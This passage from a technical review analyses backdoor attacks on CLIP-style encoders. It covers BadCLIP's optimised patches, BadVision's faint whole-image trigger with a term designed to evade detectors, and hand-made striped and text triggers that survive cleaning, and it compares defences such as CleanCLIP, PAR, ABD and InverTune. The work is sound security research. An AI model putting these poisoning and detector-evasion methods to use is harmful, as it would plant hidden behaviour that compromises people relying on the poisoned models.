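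*BadCLIP: Trigger-Aware Prompt Learning for Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a different attack with the same name, which leaves all of CLIP's weights unchanged. The backdoor is in a small added network that uses the image to generate part of each class caption as a list of learned vectors. When the image contains a faint optimised pattern, this network changes the captions' embeddings so that CLIP picks the target class. The victim is a customer who buys such learned captions from a dishonest supplier. The attack needs only 16 training images per class and succeeded more than 99% of the time on average over 11 datasets. CLIP's encoders contain no backdoor for fine-tuning to remove, since the attack never altered them. Xun and colleagues tested CleanerCLIP against the attack by Liang and colleagues, not this one.

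### The argument for survival

Liang and colleagues describe poisoning and cleaning as two rounds of Bayesian updating. Pre-training gives a distribution over the model's weights Θ, the poisoned data D₁ change it, and the defender's clean data D₂ change it again:

$$P(\Theta\mid D_2,D_1)\ \propto\ P(D_2\mid\Theta,D_1)\,P(D_1\mid\Theta)\,P(\Theta)$$

A successful defence would return the distribution to P(Θ), as if the poisoned data had never existed. Liang and colleagues draw two aims for an attacker from this: the poisoning should change the weights very little, and the poisoned data should resemble the clean data that a defender will use. Bayes' rule can be used to state these aims but doesn't imply either of them, so they need separate justification.

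The case for small weight changes rests on how the contrastive loss behaves. Let p be the probability that the model gives to an image's paired caption, and s their cosine similarity. The loss for that image is −log p, and its slope is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial s}=-\frac{1-p}{\tau}$$

which approaches zero as p approaches 1. A patch that already matches the target's captions therefore starts with a higher p and gives training less reason to move the weights. This much follows from the loss. It puts no limit on the total distance the weights travel over a whole training run, and the argument in *BadCLIP* contains no such limit.

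Liang and colleagues present small changes mainly as a way to escape detection. These changes may not also help against cleaning, because a small change might be easier to reverse. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how they could help. The attack's score is a patched dog image's similarity to "banana" minus its similarity to "dog", so a positive score means the attack works.

| Patch | Clean model | After poisoning | After cleaning undoes 80% of the change |
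|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.09 | +0.12 | −0.048 |
| Optimised | −0.01 | +0.12 | +0.016 |

Cleaning is equally thorough in both rows, but the optimised patch still works because it started so close to the boundary. In the extreme case, which Liang and colleagues call the ideal one, the patch would fool the clean model without any poisoning, so even restoring the original weights exactly would not stop the attack.

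Fine-tuning on clean image-caption pairs can overwrite a backdoor if those pairs conflict with the poisoned ones. But if patched images have embeddings like those of real bananas, and are paired with real banana captions, the model learns much the same association from clean banana pairs as it did from the poisoned pairs.

The supplementary material states this as a theorem. Let L_c be the contrastive loss on clean data, L_p the same loss on poisoned data, and η the size of one training step. After one step on clean data, the loss on poisoned data is approximately

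$$L_p(\Theta-\eta\nabla L_c)\ \approx\ L_p(\Theta)-\eta\,\langle\nabla L_p,\nabla L_c\rangle$$

If the two gradients do not point in opposing directions, their inner product is zero or positive. To this approximation, the step then does not increase the loss on the poisoned pairs, and the model keeps its backdoor.

This step is a correct first-order calculation, but it depends on the gradient condition, which the supplement assumes. The supplement justifies the condition on the grounds that poisoned pairs and clean target pairs have nearly the same distribution, so one set can stand in for the other. But similar embeddings do not guarantee similar gradients. A patched dog photograph and a banana photograph are very different inputs, and the network may reach the same output through different weights. The defender's data also consist mostly of things other than bananas. Clean photographs of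 dogs with captions about dogs could well weaken the backdoor, since most of a patched dog photograph still shows a dog. *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) later derived the gradient condition from stated assumptions about the embeddings and the network.

The theorem also doesn't fully cover CleanCLIP, because it applies only to the contrastive loss and not to the augmentation loss, which accounts for most of CleanCLIP's effect against a backdoor. The argument that the trigger should survive CleanCLIP is therefore heuristic, and the evidence for it comes from experiments.

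### The original results

Liang and colleagues backdoored OpenAI's ResNet-50 model by training it on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, with "banana" as the target. They then fine-tuned it on clean pairs, either with the contrastive loss alone or with CleanCLIP. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Attack | Trigger | No defence | Contrastive loss only | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
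| BadNets | Noise patch | 96.34 | 64.52 | 17.13 |
| Blended | Faint overlay | 97.69 | 57.85 | 18.43 |
| SIG | Wave pattern | 80.38 | 30.89 | 21.72 |
| SSBA | Invisible, differs by image | 50.28 | 3.80 | 4.13 |
| TrojVQA | Patch optimised for one sentence | 98.21 | 84.50 | 44.30 |
| BadCLIP | Patch optimised for captions and images | 98.81 | 92.50 | 89.60 |

Most of these attacks look equally strong before cleaning, but CleanCLIP stopped more than four in five BadNets attacks and fewer than one in ten BadCLIP attacks. TrojVQA, whose patch is optimised for a single sentence, falls between the two, as we would expect from the argument.

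The cleaning was strong enough to affect the model. It lowered the BadCLIP model's clean accuracy from 58.60% to 53.98%, a much larger loss than the 1.4 points in the original CleanCLIP experiment. An unpoisoned model lost about as much, falling from 59.69% to 55.44%.

BadCLIP's backdoor also survived cleaning with image-text pairs from a different dataset. Its success rate was 87.21% after cleaning with SBU Captions and 79.96% with COCO, although clean accuracy fell to about 49% in both cases. After cleaning with the original clean data, the backdoor worked on 90% to 97% of triggered images from four variants of ImageNet, which include sketches and artworks.

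It is unclear how much clean data *BadCLIP* used, because its main text gives 100,000 pairs and its supplement gives 10,000. Bansal and colleagues had used 250,000 on the same type of model. Later experiments on ResNet-50 found lower success rates for BadCLIP after CleanCLIP, including the 69.87% from Xun and colleagues and 19.97% in *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026).

### Which parts of the attack matter

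Liang and colleagues also tested the parts of the objective separately. Every version in this table succeeded more than 97% of the time before cleaning.

| Version of the attack | ASR after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|
| TrojVQA, for comparison | 44.30 |
| Image terms only | 65.24 |
| Text term only | 74.47 |
| Text and image terms | 87.56 |
| Text and image terms, with selected photographs | 89.60 |

The text and image terms each helped, and using both worked better than using either alone. This fits the claim that a trigger should resemble the target in both text and images. The last row shows the full method, in which the attacker also chooses which photographs receive the patch.

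The choice of which photographs to poison can matter far more than the two points in the table suggest. The supplement reports a separate test with a patch optimised only for natural captions. When the attacker poisoned randomly chosen photographs, 72.53% of attacks succeeded after CleanCLIP. When the attacker poisoned only photographs that CLIP already found close to "banana", the rate dropped to 24.54%, not far above the 17.13% for the BadNets noise patch, so optimising the patch is evidently not enough by itself. The model probably learned the patch less strongly because these photographs already matched "banana" fairly well, much as happens in label-consistent poisoning.

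Optimising for template captions such as "a photo of a banana" gave 60.96% after CleanCLIP, compared with 72.53% for natural captions. The BadNets, Blended, SIG and SSBA attacks all used templates. BadNets also placed its patch at random positions, while BadCLIP always placed its patch in the middle of the image. So the 72-point gap between BadNets and BadCLIP does not measure the effect of optimisation alone.

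BadCLIP differed most from other attacks when tested on a classifier that uses no captions. Liang and colleagues froze the poisoned image encoder and trained a linear classifier on its output with 50,000 clean, labelled ImageNet images. BadCLIP's patch fooled this classifier 99.14% of the time, or 66.40% if CleanCLIP had cleaned the encoder first, while no other attack exceeded 0.2%.

The image terms may explain this. A linear classifier learns what a banana is from photographs, so a triggered image's embedding has to lie near those of real banana photographs to fool it, and being near the embedding of the word "banana" doesn't help. However, the result for the hand-made triggers depends on the set-up. In the CleanCLIP experiments, which trained the poisoned model from scratch, a noise patch fooled a similar linear classifier 89.81% of the time.

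### BadVision and the shape of the trigger

BadCLIP's patch covers only half a percent of the image, but it is visible on close inspection. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders for Large Vision Language Models*, Liu and Zhang (2025) instead use a single faint pattern that covers the whole image, changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, and works on any image.

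BadVision attacks models that answer questions about pictures. One of these, LLaVA, uses CLIP's image encoder frozen, so it inherits any backdoor in the encoder. The attacker chooses one target picture, such as a cat lying on a rug, and the trigger is meant to give every image it is added to nearly the same embedding as that picture. LLaVA then describes the cat and can answer questions about it.

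Poisoned captions are a poor tool for this purpose, because a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows. When Liu and Zhang tried BadCLIP on a ViT-B/32 encoder, the average similarity between triggered images and their chosen picture rose only from 0.232 to 0.244. BadVision therefore works on the image embeddings directly. With the original encoder f₀ fixed, the attacker looks for the pattern δ that brings images closest to the target picture. Training then produces a backdoored encoder f′ by minimising

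$$\mathcal{L}=-\cos\bigl(f'(x+\delta),f_0(x_{\text{target}})\bigr)-\cos\bigl(f'(x),f_0(x)\bigr)-\cos\bigl(f'(x+\nu),f_0(x+\nu)\bigr)$$

averaged over many images x. The first term moves triggered images to the target. The second keeps the embeddings of clean images where they were, so that LLaVA behaves normally without the trigger.

Liu and Zhang call the third term "trigger focus". A backdoored encoder tends to become too sensitive to faint patterns in general, and a detector can exploit this by searching for any small pattern that makes image embeddings cluster. During training, the attacker runs a similar search for a pattern ν that differs from the real trigger, and makes the encoder respond to ν as the original encoder did.

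In BadVision's results, optimising the trigger accounted for nearly half of the total rise in similarity to the target picture, before any backdoor was trained into the encoder. Untouched COCO photographs had an average similarity of 0.286 to the target in the clean CLIP encoder. Adding a faint pattern optimised against that encoder raised the similarity to 0.548, and LLaVA described the target in 21% of cases. Training the backdoor into the encoder raised these figures to 0.850 and 100%.

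In Liu and Zhang's ablation, keeping the changes small was not enough to hide the backdoor. Optimising the trigger did leave clean images closer to their original embeddings (a similarity of 0.971, against 0.955 without optimisation), as one would expect if training had less to change. But it also made the backdoor easier to detect, lowering the detector's score from 0.181 to 0.051, where a score below 0.1 signals a backdoor. The attacker also had to train against the detector's kind of search by adding trigger focus, which raised the score to 0.220, almost the same as the clean encoder's 0.223.

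BadVision still succeeded 94.17% of the time after the encoder was fine-tuned on 30,000 clean Flickr images. This figure is the rate at which LLaVA's caption mentions the main content of the target picture. It isn't comparable to BadCLIP's 89.60%, which was measured against a different defence, CleanCLIP, and is the rate at which CLIP assigns an ImageNet photograph to the wrong class.

A trigger's shape matters because many defences search for a pattern that resembles it. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of shape on two ViT-B/32 encoders, one with BadVision's backdoor and one with BadCLIP's. They optimised either a patch or a faint whole-image change to disturb each image's embedding as much as possible, without using the real trigger or the target. They then measured how much higher the probability of the attacker's target was than with a random pattern of the same shape.

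| Backdoor | Rise with whole-image change (points) | Rise with patch (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BadVision | 30.61 | 0.03 |
| BadCLIP | 0.11 | 3.43 |

The target class's 3.43-point rise was the largest of any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, even though the patch was twice as wide as BadCLIP's trigger and in a different place. When the patch had the wrong shape, the target ranked only 218th for BadVision and 147th for BadCLIP.

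Patches and whole-image changes also seem to affect different parts of the network. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, found that patches mainly alter attention heads, which combine information from different places in the image, and that the affected heads are mostly in the last layer. Whole-image changes mainly alter the multi-layer perceptrons, which process each position separately, across several late layers. Repairing only the last layer's attention heads would probably miss much of a backdoor like BadVision's.

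Wang and colleagues showed how this affects InverTune, a defence that uses an optimised patch to guess the attacker's target before removing the backdoor. Against the ordinary BadCLIP patch, InverTune correctly identified the target as "banana". When they replaced the patch with an optimised whole-image trigger and kept the target and everything else the same, InverTune wrongly identified the target as "screen".

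## Is it the optimisation that defeats the defences?

CleanCLIP trains the image encoder to ignore the changes that AutoAugment makes. BadCLIP's patch may survive this training only because it resembles none of those changes, rather than because it is close to the target. If so, an attacker would not need to optimise the trigger, because any pattern unlike the augmentations would work. Singh and colleagues tested this idea in *Perturb and Recover* (posted in 2024, published in the Findings of CVPR in 2026).

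### Stripes, triangles and text

Singh and colleagues designed four triggers without using any model. One is a 16-by-16-pixel patch, the same size as BadCLIP's, with stripes one pixel wide in strong colours such as pure red or cyan. The other three are overlays, like the Blended trigger: faint stripes of the same kind, low-contrast triangles, and the word "Watermarked" in red. They planted each trigger in OpenAI's models with "banana" as the target, then ran CleanCLIP on 250,000 clean pairs. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

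| Trigger | ResNet-50, before | ResNet-50, after CleanCLIP | ViT-B/32, before | ViT-B/32, after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch (BadNets) | 99.2 | 14.5 | 89.9 | 6.4 |
| Striped patch | 99.8 | 62.3 | 99.1 | 86.8 |
| Optimised patch (BadCLIP) | 98.8 | 40.1 | 95.0 | 19.6 |
| Noise overlay (Blended) | 99.4 | 19.5 | 50.9 | 0.1 |
| Striped overlay | 95.6 | 61.8 | 99.8 | 15.2 |
| Triangle overlay | 85.7 | 48.7 | 99.7 | 91.4 |
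| Text overlay | 95.6 | 42.4 | 99.8 | 62.9 |

Replacing the noise in the patch with stripes made the backdoor far harder to remove from both encoders. After defence, the striped patch also had a higher attack success rate than BadCLIP's optimised patch, by 22 points on ResNet-50 and 67 on ViT-B/32. Results were similar on larger and newer models. On ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP encoder, the striped patch still succeeded 84.5% of the time after CleanCLIP, and the text trigger 83.4%. On SigLIP, which is like CLIP but uses a different training loss, the rates were 56.8% and 87.6%.

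So a trigger can survive CleanCLIP without being optimised. That makes the threat wider than *BadCLIP* suggested, because an outsider who can only edit web pages could use stripes or a watermark. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, a tenth of the rate used for the table, the striped patch still worked 92% of the time before cleaning.

The ResNet-50 comparison with BadCLIP is less clear because the poisoning rates differed. Singh and colleagues used the backdoored model released by Liang and colleagues, in which 0.3% of the training pairs were poisoned, against 0.5% for the striped patch. When they planted the striped patch at 0.25%, its success rate after CleanCLIP was about 40%, nearly the same as BadCLIP's. The order reverses in their retrieval test on COCO, where BadCLIP kept a success rate of 62.6% and the striped patch 52.1%. BadCLIP may do better there because its patch was fitted to natural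 captions, while the striped patch was linked to its target through templates such as "an image of a banana".

The ViT-B/32 comparison is fairer because Singh and colleagues optimised a BadCLIP patch themselves, using the original code, and planted it on the same training schedule as the other triggers. The striped patch kept 86.8% and the BadCLIP patch kept 19.6%. On COCO, the figures were 84.7% and 28.5%.

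Singh and colleagues do not seem to have handicapped CleanCLIP, although they were proposing a competing defence, PAR, which avoids strong augmentations. They chose CleanCLIP's settings on the ResNet-50 model with the striped patch, and with those settings it also removed more of BadCLIP than it had for Liang and colleagues.

### Does a heavier augmentation loss help?

If a trigger survives because it looks unlike the augmentations, giving the augmentation loss more weight shouldn't remove it. Bansal and colleagues varied this weight, λ₂, from 0.5 to 8 on a model backdoored with the Blended noise overlay, keeping the weight of the contrastive loss at 1. Each increase lowered the attack success rate, and clean accuracy hardly changed. Raising λ₂ from 1 to 8 also cut the success rate of a noise patch from 24.6% to 14%, on a model trained with 1,500 poisoned pairs and only 500,000 clean ones.

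Singh and colleagues raised the weight as high as 1,000 on the ResNet-50 model with the striped patch. The attack success rate stayed roughly constant, even at weights large enough to reduce clean accuracy.

The difference between noise and striped triggers could explain the contrast, but the two teams also used different models. Bansal and colleagues trained theirs from scratch on CC3M, while Singh and colleagues started from OpenAI's much stronger model. Stronger pre-training may make a backdoor harder to remove. Verma et al. (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-Training Objective*, trained models on 3 million and 6 million pairs with several pre-training objectives. CleanCLIP failed to remove the backdoor from models trained with an objective that gives higher zero-shot accuracy, even after extensive tuning. A sweep on OpenAI's model with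 a noise trigger would separate the two explanations, but Singh and colleagues plotted only the striped patch.

They drew the stronger conclusion from their sweep that CleanCLIP removes backdoors by damaging the model, and that its augmentation loss contributes nothing. Their evidence is that tripling the learning rate cut the striped patch's success rate from 89.1% to 16.8% but also lowered clean accuracy from 55.5% to 49.8%. The conclusion is reasonable for this trigger but too broad for CleanCLIP in general, because in the original experiments adding the augmentation loss removed most of a noise-patch backdoor that the contrastive loss alone had left intact.

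### Adding stripes to the augmentations

The most direct test of the rival explanation changes only the augmentations. Singh and colleagues added stripes to the augmentations that CleanCLIP applies to its images and cleaned two of the ResNet-50 models again.

| Backdoor | ASR, standard CleanCLIP | ASR, stripes added | CA, standard | CA, stripes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped overlay | 61.8 | 0.1 | 53.1 | 53.3 |
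| Text overlay | 42.4 | 34.6 | 53.3 | 52.9 |

The striped overlay almost completely stopped working, with no loss of accuracy. When some of the altered copies have stripes, the encoder can match them with their originals only by ignoring the stripes, but the backdoor works only if the encoder detects them. The text backdoor weakened by only eight points, so learning to ignore one structured pattern gave little protection against another.

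This result supports the view that CleanCLIP works best on triggers that its augmentations happen to cover. It also shows that the augmentation loss can remove a backdoor from OpenAI's model without damaging the model, which contradicts the broader conclusion from the weight sweep. The result is of little help to defenders, because an attacker can choose from an unlimited number of patterns.

Singh and colleagues did not repeat the test with BadCLIP's patch, and an experiment in the supplementary material of *BadCLIP* does little to fill this gap. Liang and colleagues used CleanCLIP's own augmentations of images and captions while optimising the patch, and its success rate after cleaning rose only from 72.53% to 74.47%. But they altered the photographs before pasting in the patch, so the patch itself never went through AutoAugment. We can therefore infer very little from the small gain about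 whether the patch survives because the augmentations don't resemble it.

### Where the rival explanation falls short

CleanCLIP augments images with AutoAugment, which rotates and shears them and changes their colour, contrast and sharpness, but does not add noise. Singh and colleagues incorrectly assume that random noise is probably among the augmentations, and suggest that this is why CleanCLIP removes noise triggers easily. Some of AutoAugment's changes may still disturb a noise pattern more than a striped one, though nobody in these studies measured that. "Unlike the augmentations" is therefore a loose description of the triggers that survive, and it is hard to tell in advance which triggers it covers.

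The results also vary in ways that the augmentations alone cannot explain. On ResNet-50 the striped overlay survived CleanCLIP better than the triangles, 61.8% against 48.7%. On ViT-B/32 the order reversed, with 91.4% for the triangles and 15.2% for the stripes. The triggers and augmentations were the same on both encoders, so the difference must come from the encoder or from how it learned the backdoor.

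The success rate also depends on the target. With the striped patch on ResNet-50, it was 62.3% after CleanCLIP for "banana", 37.7% for "refrigerator" and 72.9% for "strawberry". This 35-point range is wider than the gap between the striped patch and BadCLIP on the same encoder. But the patch survived with all three targets, so its survival probably isn't due to stripes happening to lie near bananas in CLIP's embedding space, a coincidence that could have rescued the original explanation.

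RoCLIP is a further complication because it uses the same strong augmentations as CleanCLIP. When Singh and colleagues adapted it to fine-tune OpenAI's ResNet-50 model, it reduced the striped overlay, a structured trigger, from 95.6% to 7.0% but left the ordinary noise patch, which is unstructured, at 75.1%. The comparison with CleanCLIP is not exact, since RoCLIP trained on data that still contained the poisoned pairs and ended with a clean accuracy of only about 48%. Still, if likeness to the augmentations were decisive, RoCLIP should have handled the noise patch better than the stripes.

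### Do BadCLIP's images really join the target's?

The original argument for BadCLIP is that clean photographs of the target reinforce the backdoor. The problem is that this assumes the photographs have nearly the same embeddings as the triggered images.

In *InverTune*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) planted BadCLIP's backdoor with "mushroom" as the target. They then plotted the embeddings of triggered images in two dimensions, along with those of clean photographs from ten categories, including mushrooms. The triggered images formed a cluster separate from the real mushrooms, but they were still more similar to the text for "mushroom" than to the text for their true class.

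Neither BadCLIP's trigger optimisation nor the poisoning that follows requires a triggered photograph of a dog to be embedded among real photographs of mushrooms. Moving the triggered photograph away from its original helps to satisfy the image term of the optimisation objective, and the poisoning pulls triggered images towards captions.

Bansal and colleagues also found a separate cluster for hand-made triggers, so in this respect BadCLIP looks like an ordinary backdoor. The closeness of its triggered images to the target's text isn't distinctive either, because any backdoor that works in zero-shot classification must have it. In Singh and colleagues' plots, after cleaning with CleanCLIP, images carrying the noise patch mixed with their clean originals, but images carrying the striped patch stayed in a separate group. Triggered images can evidently stay separate through cleaning even when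 the trigger wasn't optimised to place them near the target.

The plots are weak evidence about distance because they use t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two. It is designed to keep neighbouring points together, but it can distort the gaps between clusters. BadCLIP's cluster could be much closer to the target than a noise patch's cluster, and Sun and colleagues did not plot the two side by side.

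The plots are also consistent with the finding that BadCLIP's patch fools a linear classifier trained on photographs. Such a classifier only checks which side of a boundary an embedding falls on, and triggered images can lie on the banana side without mixing with the real bananas. But the argument that clean photographs reinforce the backdoor assumes that training on real bananas affects triggered images in much the same way. That assumption is harder to defend if the two groups occupy different regions, because the network may be using different features to recognise them.

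### Which parts of CLIP carry the backdoor?

He and colleagues, who traced patches mainly to attention heads and whole-image triggers mainly to multi-layer perceptrons, used a method that relies on the fact that a transformer builds an image's representation by adding up the outputs of its components. In schematic form,

$$r(x)=\sum_{l,h,p}a_{l,h,p}(x)+\sum_{l}m_l(x)$$

where $a_{l,h,p}$ is what attention head h in layer l contributes from position p in the image, and $m_l$ is the contribution of the multi-layer perceptron in layer l. Comparing these terms for backdoored and ordinary images shows which components a trigger affects.

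Most of the affected heads are in the last layer, but even there some heads kept their usual roles, such as responding to colour or location. A backdoor therefore need not affect the whole encoder, which helps to explain how the model can behave normally on clean images.

*DetectViT* (2026), a method for detecting triggered images when a vision transformer is in use, relies on a related contrast. A conspicuous trigger draws all the attention heads towards the same region, whereas a faint overlay affects different heads in different ways. This need not conflict with the finding that some heads escape, because He and colleagues examined what each head adds to the representation, while *DetectViT* examines where the heads attend. A head could attend to the trigger and still contribute mostly information about colour.

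Both studies distinguish triggers by shape or visibility, which an attacker can choose with or without optimisation. But shape does not predict whether a backdoor survives cleaning. The noise patch and the striped patch are both local and the same size, so they probably affect similar components, yet on ViT-B/32 CleanCLIP left one at 6.4% and the other at 86.8%. The component analysis is more useful for deciding where to look for a backdoor than for explaining why cleaning fails. It also applies less directly to ResNet-50, the encoder in the original BadCLIP experiments, because that network uses attention only in its final pooling step.

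### What optimisation adds

Optimising the patch helps it survive the defences. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, BadCLIP's patch kept nearly three times the success rate of the noise patch on ResNet-50 and three times on ViT-B/32. Not all of that gap comes from optimisation, since BadCLIP also places the patch in a fixed position and selects which photographs to poison.

Better evidence comes from the original ablation, in which every version used an optimised patch. After CleanCLIP, a patch fitted to many captions and to photographs succeeded about twice as often as one fitted to a single sentence. The rival explanation could account for this only if fitting the patch better to bananas also happened to make it less like AutoAugment's changes, which seems unlikely.

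Optimisation may also let a backdoor work where no captions are involved. Singh and colleagues write that their backdoors do not work without the text encoder and so do not transfer easily to larger models that use only CLIP's image encoder. BadCLIP's patch does fool a classifier that uses no captions, but so did a noise patch when Bansal and colleagues trained the poisoned model from scratch.

A trigger can thus survive CleanCLIP because it is close to the target in embedding space or because CleanCLIP's augmentations don't cover its pattern. BadCLIP's patch may benefit from both. Adding similar-looking patches, optimised for other targets, to CleanCLIP's augmentations could show how much each contributes. If BadCLIP's backdoor then disappeared, as the striped overlay's did, the patch's position in embedding space would matter less than Liang and colleagues supposed.

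## Do defences that act on the embeddings remove optimised triggers?

CleanCLIP works best on triggers that resemble its augmentations, but a defender cannot know in advance what the trigger looks like. Four later defences act on the embeddings. PAR pushes a model's embeddings away from those of its poisoned version. Adversarial Backdoor Defense, InverTune and GARD search for changes to an image that distort its embedding, because a backdoor makes the encoder easy to push towards the attacker's target, and then use these changes to retrain the encoder. All four weaken BadCLIP's optimised patch, but by very different amounts. In a direct comparison of PAR, InverTune and GARD, only GARD reduced the attack success rates of both BadCLIP and BadVision to below 1%.

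### Pushing the model away from its poisoned state

PAR, short for Perturb and Recover, is the alternative to CleanCLIP that Singh and colleagues proposed. It keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model and fine-tunes another copy on clean image-caption pairs. For each batch of N images, it measures how far the embeddings have moved from their old positions:

$$S_{\text{img}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert f(x_n)-f_P(x_n)\rVert^2$$

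Here $f_P$ is the frozen poisoned encoder and f the encoder in training. $S_{\text{txt}}$ is the same quantity for captions. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}-\tfrac12\Bigl(\mathbb{1}[S_{\text{img}}\le\tau]\,S_{\text{img}}+\mathbb{1}[S_{\text{txt}}\le\tau]\,S_{\text{txt}}\Bigr)$$

where τ is now a distance threshold, not CLIP's temperature. The minus sign rewards the model for moving away from the poisoned copy. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 while the distance is at or below τ and 0 once it is above, so the reward stops when the embeddings have moved far enough. From then on, training only lowers CLIP's ordinary loss, which restores accuracy. If a later batch drifts back below the threshold, the reward switches on again.

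Since all embeddings have length 1, the distance equals 2 minus twice the average cosine similarity. Singh and colleagues set τ to 2.15, which corresponds to an average cosine of −0.075, so PAR turns the embeddings of clean images by slightly more than a right angle before it stops moving them. The model can still classify images because classification depends only on the angles between image and caption embeddings, and PAR changes both encoders. Anything that relies on the old embeddings, such as a stored search index, would probably need rebuilding.

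The loss by itself does not guarantee that the backdoor disappears. A model could in principle pass the threshold by rotating every image and caption embedding in the same way, which would leave the similarities between them unchanged and the backdoor intact. Singh and colleagues assume that moving the embeddings far enough destroys the link between trigger and target, and their evidence for this is experimental. When they cleaned the ResNet-50 model backdoored with the text overlay, CLIP's loss rose sharply at first and fell again once the embeddings reached the threshold. The attack success rate dropped as the embeddings moved towards the threshold and dropped further as CLIP's loss fell.

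These are the attack success rates, in percent, that PAR left on ImageNet:

| Trigger | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| Striped patch | 42.4 | 50.1 |
| Optimised patch (BadCLIP) | 30.4 | 18.2 |
| Striped overlay | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Triangle overlay | 10.3 | 15.9 |
| Text overlay | 18.1 | 37.3 |

PAR lowered the attack success rate more than CleanCLIP did on all of these triggers. Clean accuracy was similar because Singh and colleagues had chosen PAR's threshold to match CleanCLIP's accuracy on the striped patch. A higher threshold lowers the attack success rate further but also reduces accuracy more. The gains were largest for the overlays and smallest for BadCLIP, where PAR improved on CleanCLIP by about ten points on ResNet-50 and only 1.4 on ViT-B/32. The BadCLIP result on ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 3.1 points across three runs, so the ViT-B/32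 difference could easily be chance. After PAR, the triangle overlay still worked 91.5% of the time in COCO retrieval with ViT-B/32, compared with 15.9% on ImageNet.

Part of PAR's advantage over CleanCLIP comes from its learning-rate schedule rather than its loss. The schedule starts with a high rate, which helps the model move away from its starting point. On ResNet-50, CleanCLIP left the striped patch at 62.3%. PAR left it at 51.5% with CleanCLIP's schedule and 42.4% with its own, so the schedule accounts for nearly half of the improvement.

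PAR also uses some augmentation. It adds random noise to half the images and blanks out a patch covering 0.5% to 1% of the picture in half of them. A 16-by-16-pixel trigger covers about 0.5%. These changes are much milder than AutoAugment's, but they may help explain why PAR removes noise triggers more completely than stripes or text.

Cleaning a model does not require real photographs. When Singh and colleagues cleaned the ViT-B/32 model with 250,000 computer-generated images and captions, the striped patch's success rate fell to 15.9%, compared with 50.1% after cleaning with real data. Clean accuracy also fell, from 54.4% to 50.0%. They attribute the loss of accuracy to the difference between generated and real images, and that difference may also have moved the model further from its poisoned state.

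### Adversarial images as stand-ins for the trigger

An adversarial image contains a small change computed to make a model err. Researchers studying ordinary classifiers had found that in a backdoored model such changes often push images towards the attacker's target, even when they are not computed to reach any particular class. In *Adversarial Backdoor Defense in CLIP*, Kuang, Liang and colleagues (2024) replaced CleanCLIP's augmentations, such as rotations and colour shifts, with adversarial images, which they hoped would resemble triggered images more closely.

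The defence, ABD for short, first trains a generator to produce a universal perturbation: a single change that disrupts the match between image and caption for any image it is added to. The generator comes from an existing attack, AdvCLIP, to which Kuang and colleagues add a "backdoor loss":

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z_{\text{bd}})/\tau)}{\sum_{i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z_i)/\tau)}$$

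Here z is an image's embedding in a normal encoder, $z_{\text{bd}}$ is its embedding in the poisoned encoder, and τ is again a temperature. The loss has the same form as CLIP's, with the poisoned encoder's embedding as the correct match. It is meant to give the perturbation some of the backdoor's features. ABD then adds the perturbation to 250,000 clean images, makes the same word-level changes to their captions as CleanCLIP, and fine-tunes the poisoned model on these image-caption pairs.

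The backdoor loss requires a normal encoder, and a defender who already has one could simply use it instead. Omitting the loss seems to matter little for BadCLIP. In a test without altered captions, the defence using adversarial images left an attack success rate of 48.3% without the backdoor loss and 46.03% with it. The loss helped more against hand-made triggers, lowering the success rate from 18.39% to 10.49% for the noise patch and from 30.48% to 18.15% for the overlay.

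On ResNet-50, the complete method reduced BadCLIP's attack success rate from 98.98% to 35.96%, while clean accuracy fell from 58.62% to 53.4%. Most of the drop in attack success came from altering the images. The rate was still 74.92% after fine-tuning with CLIP's contrastive loss on unaltered image-caption pairs, and 75.7% after altering only the captions.

Kuang and colleagues report that ABD has a 53.64-point advantage over CleanCLIP, which is probably much too large. Their figures for CleanCLIP against BadCLIP, 89.6% attack success and 53.98% clean accuracy, are identical to those Liang and colleagues had published, so they probably did not come from new runs. In Kuang and colleagues' own experiments, ordinary fine-tuning did better than these CleanCLIP figures. With Singh and colleagues' settings, CleanCLIP left attack success at 40.1% on ResNet-50 with 53.8% clean accuracy, which is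 close to ABD's result.

An example from Kuang and colleagues suggests why adversarial images remove only part of the backdoor. A triggered image had a similarity score of 28.49 with the target's caption, while an adversarial image scored only 16.04. The adversarial image was closer to the target's caption than to an unrelated one (5.04), but it was still closer to its own (19.82), so it imitated the trigger only weakly. ABD also computes its perturbation before fine-tuning, so the perturbation may become less relevant as the encoder changes.

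### Reconstructing the trigger

Sun and colleagues found a similar gap when they plotted embeddings. Adversarial images and BadCLIP's triggered images were both closest to the target's caption, but they formed separate clusters. Their defence, InverTune, therefore uses an adversarial perturbation only to identify the target. It then reconstructs a trigger for that target and retunes the neurons that respond to the trigger.

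To find the target, InverTune searches for one perturbation r that makes images match some wrong caption better than the right one. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\max_{k\neq y}\langle f(x+r),g(t_k)\rangle-\langle f(x+r),g(t_y)\rangle\Bigr]$$

where y is the true class of image x. The search may use any wrong class, but a backdoor makes the target the easiest one to reach. InverTune compares the model's predictions with and without the perturbation and picks the class whose share rises most:

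$$\hat y_{\text{target}}=\arg\max_{y}\bigl(P_{\text{adv}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)\bigr)$$

For a BadCLIP backdoor aimed at "mushroom", the share of images classified as mushrooms rose by 97.23 percentage points. The next largest rise was 2.13 points, for "agaric", which is also a mushroom. For the WaNet warp, the two rises were much closer, at 26.38 points for "mushroom" and 25.99 for "agaric". In an unpoisoned model, the class with the largest rise varied between runs, from "wool" to "desktop computer".

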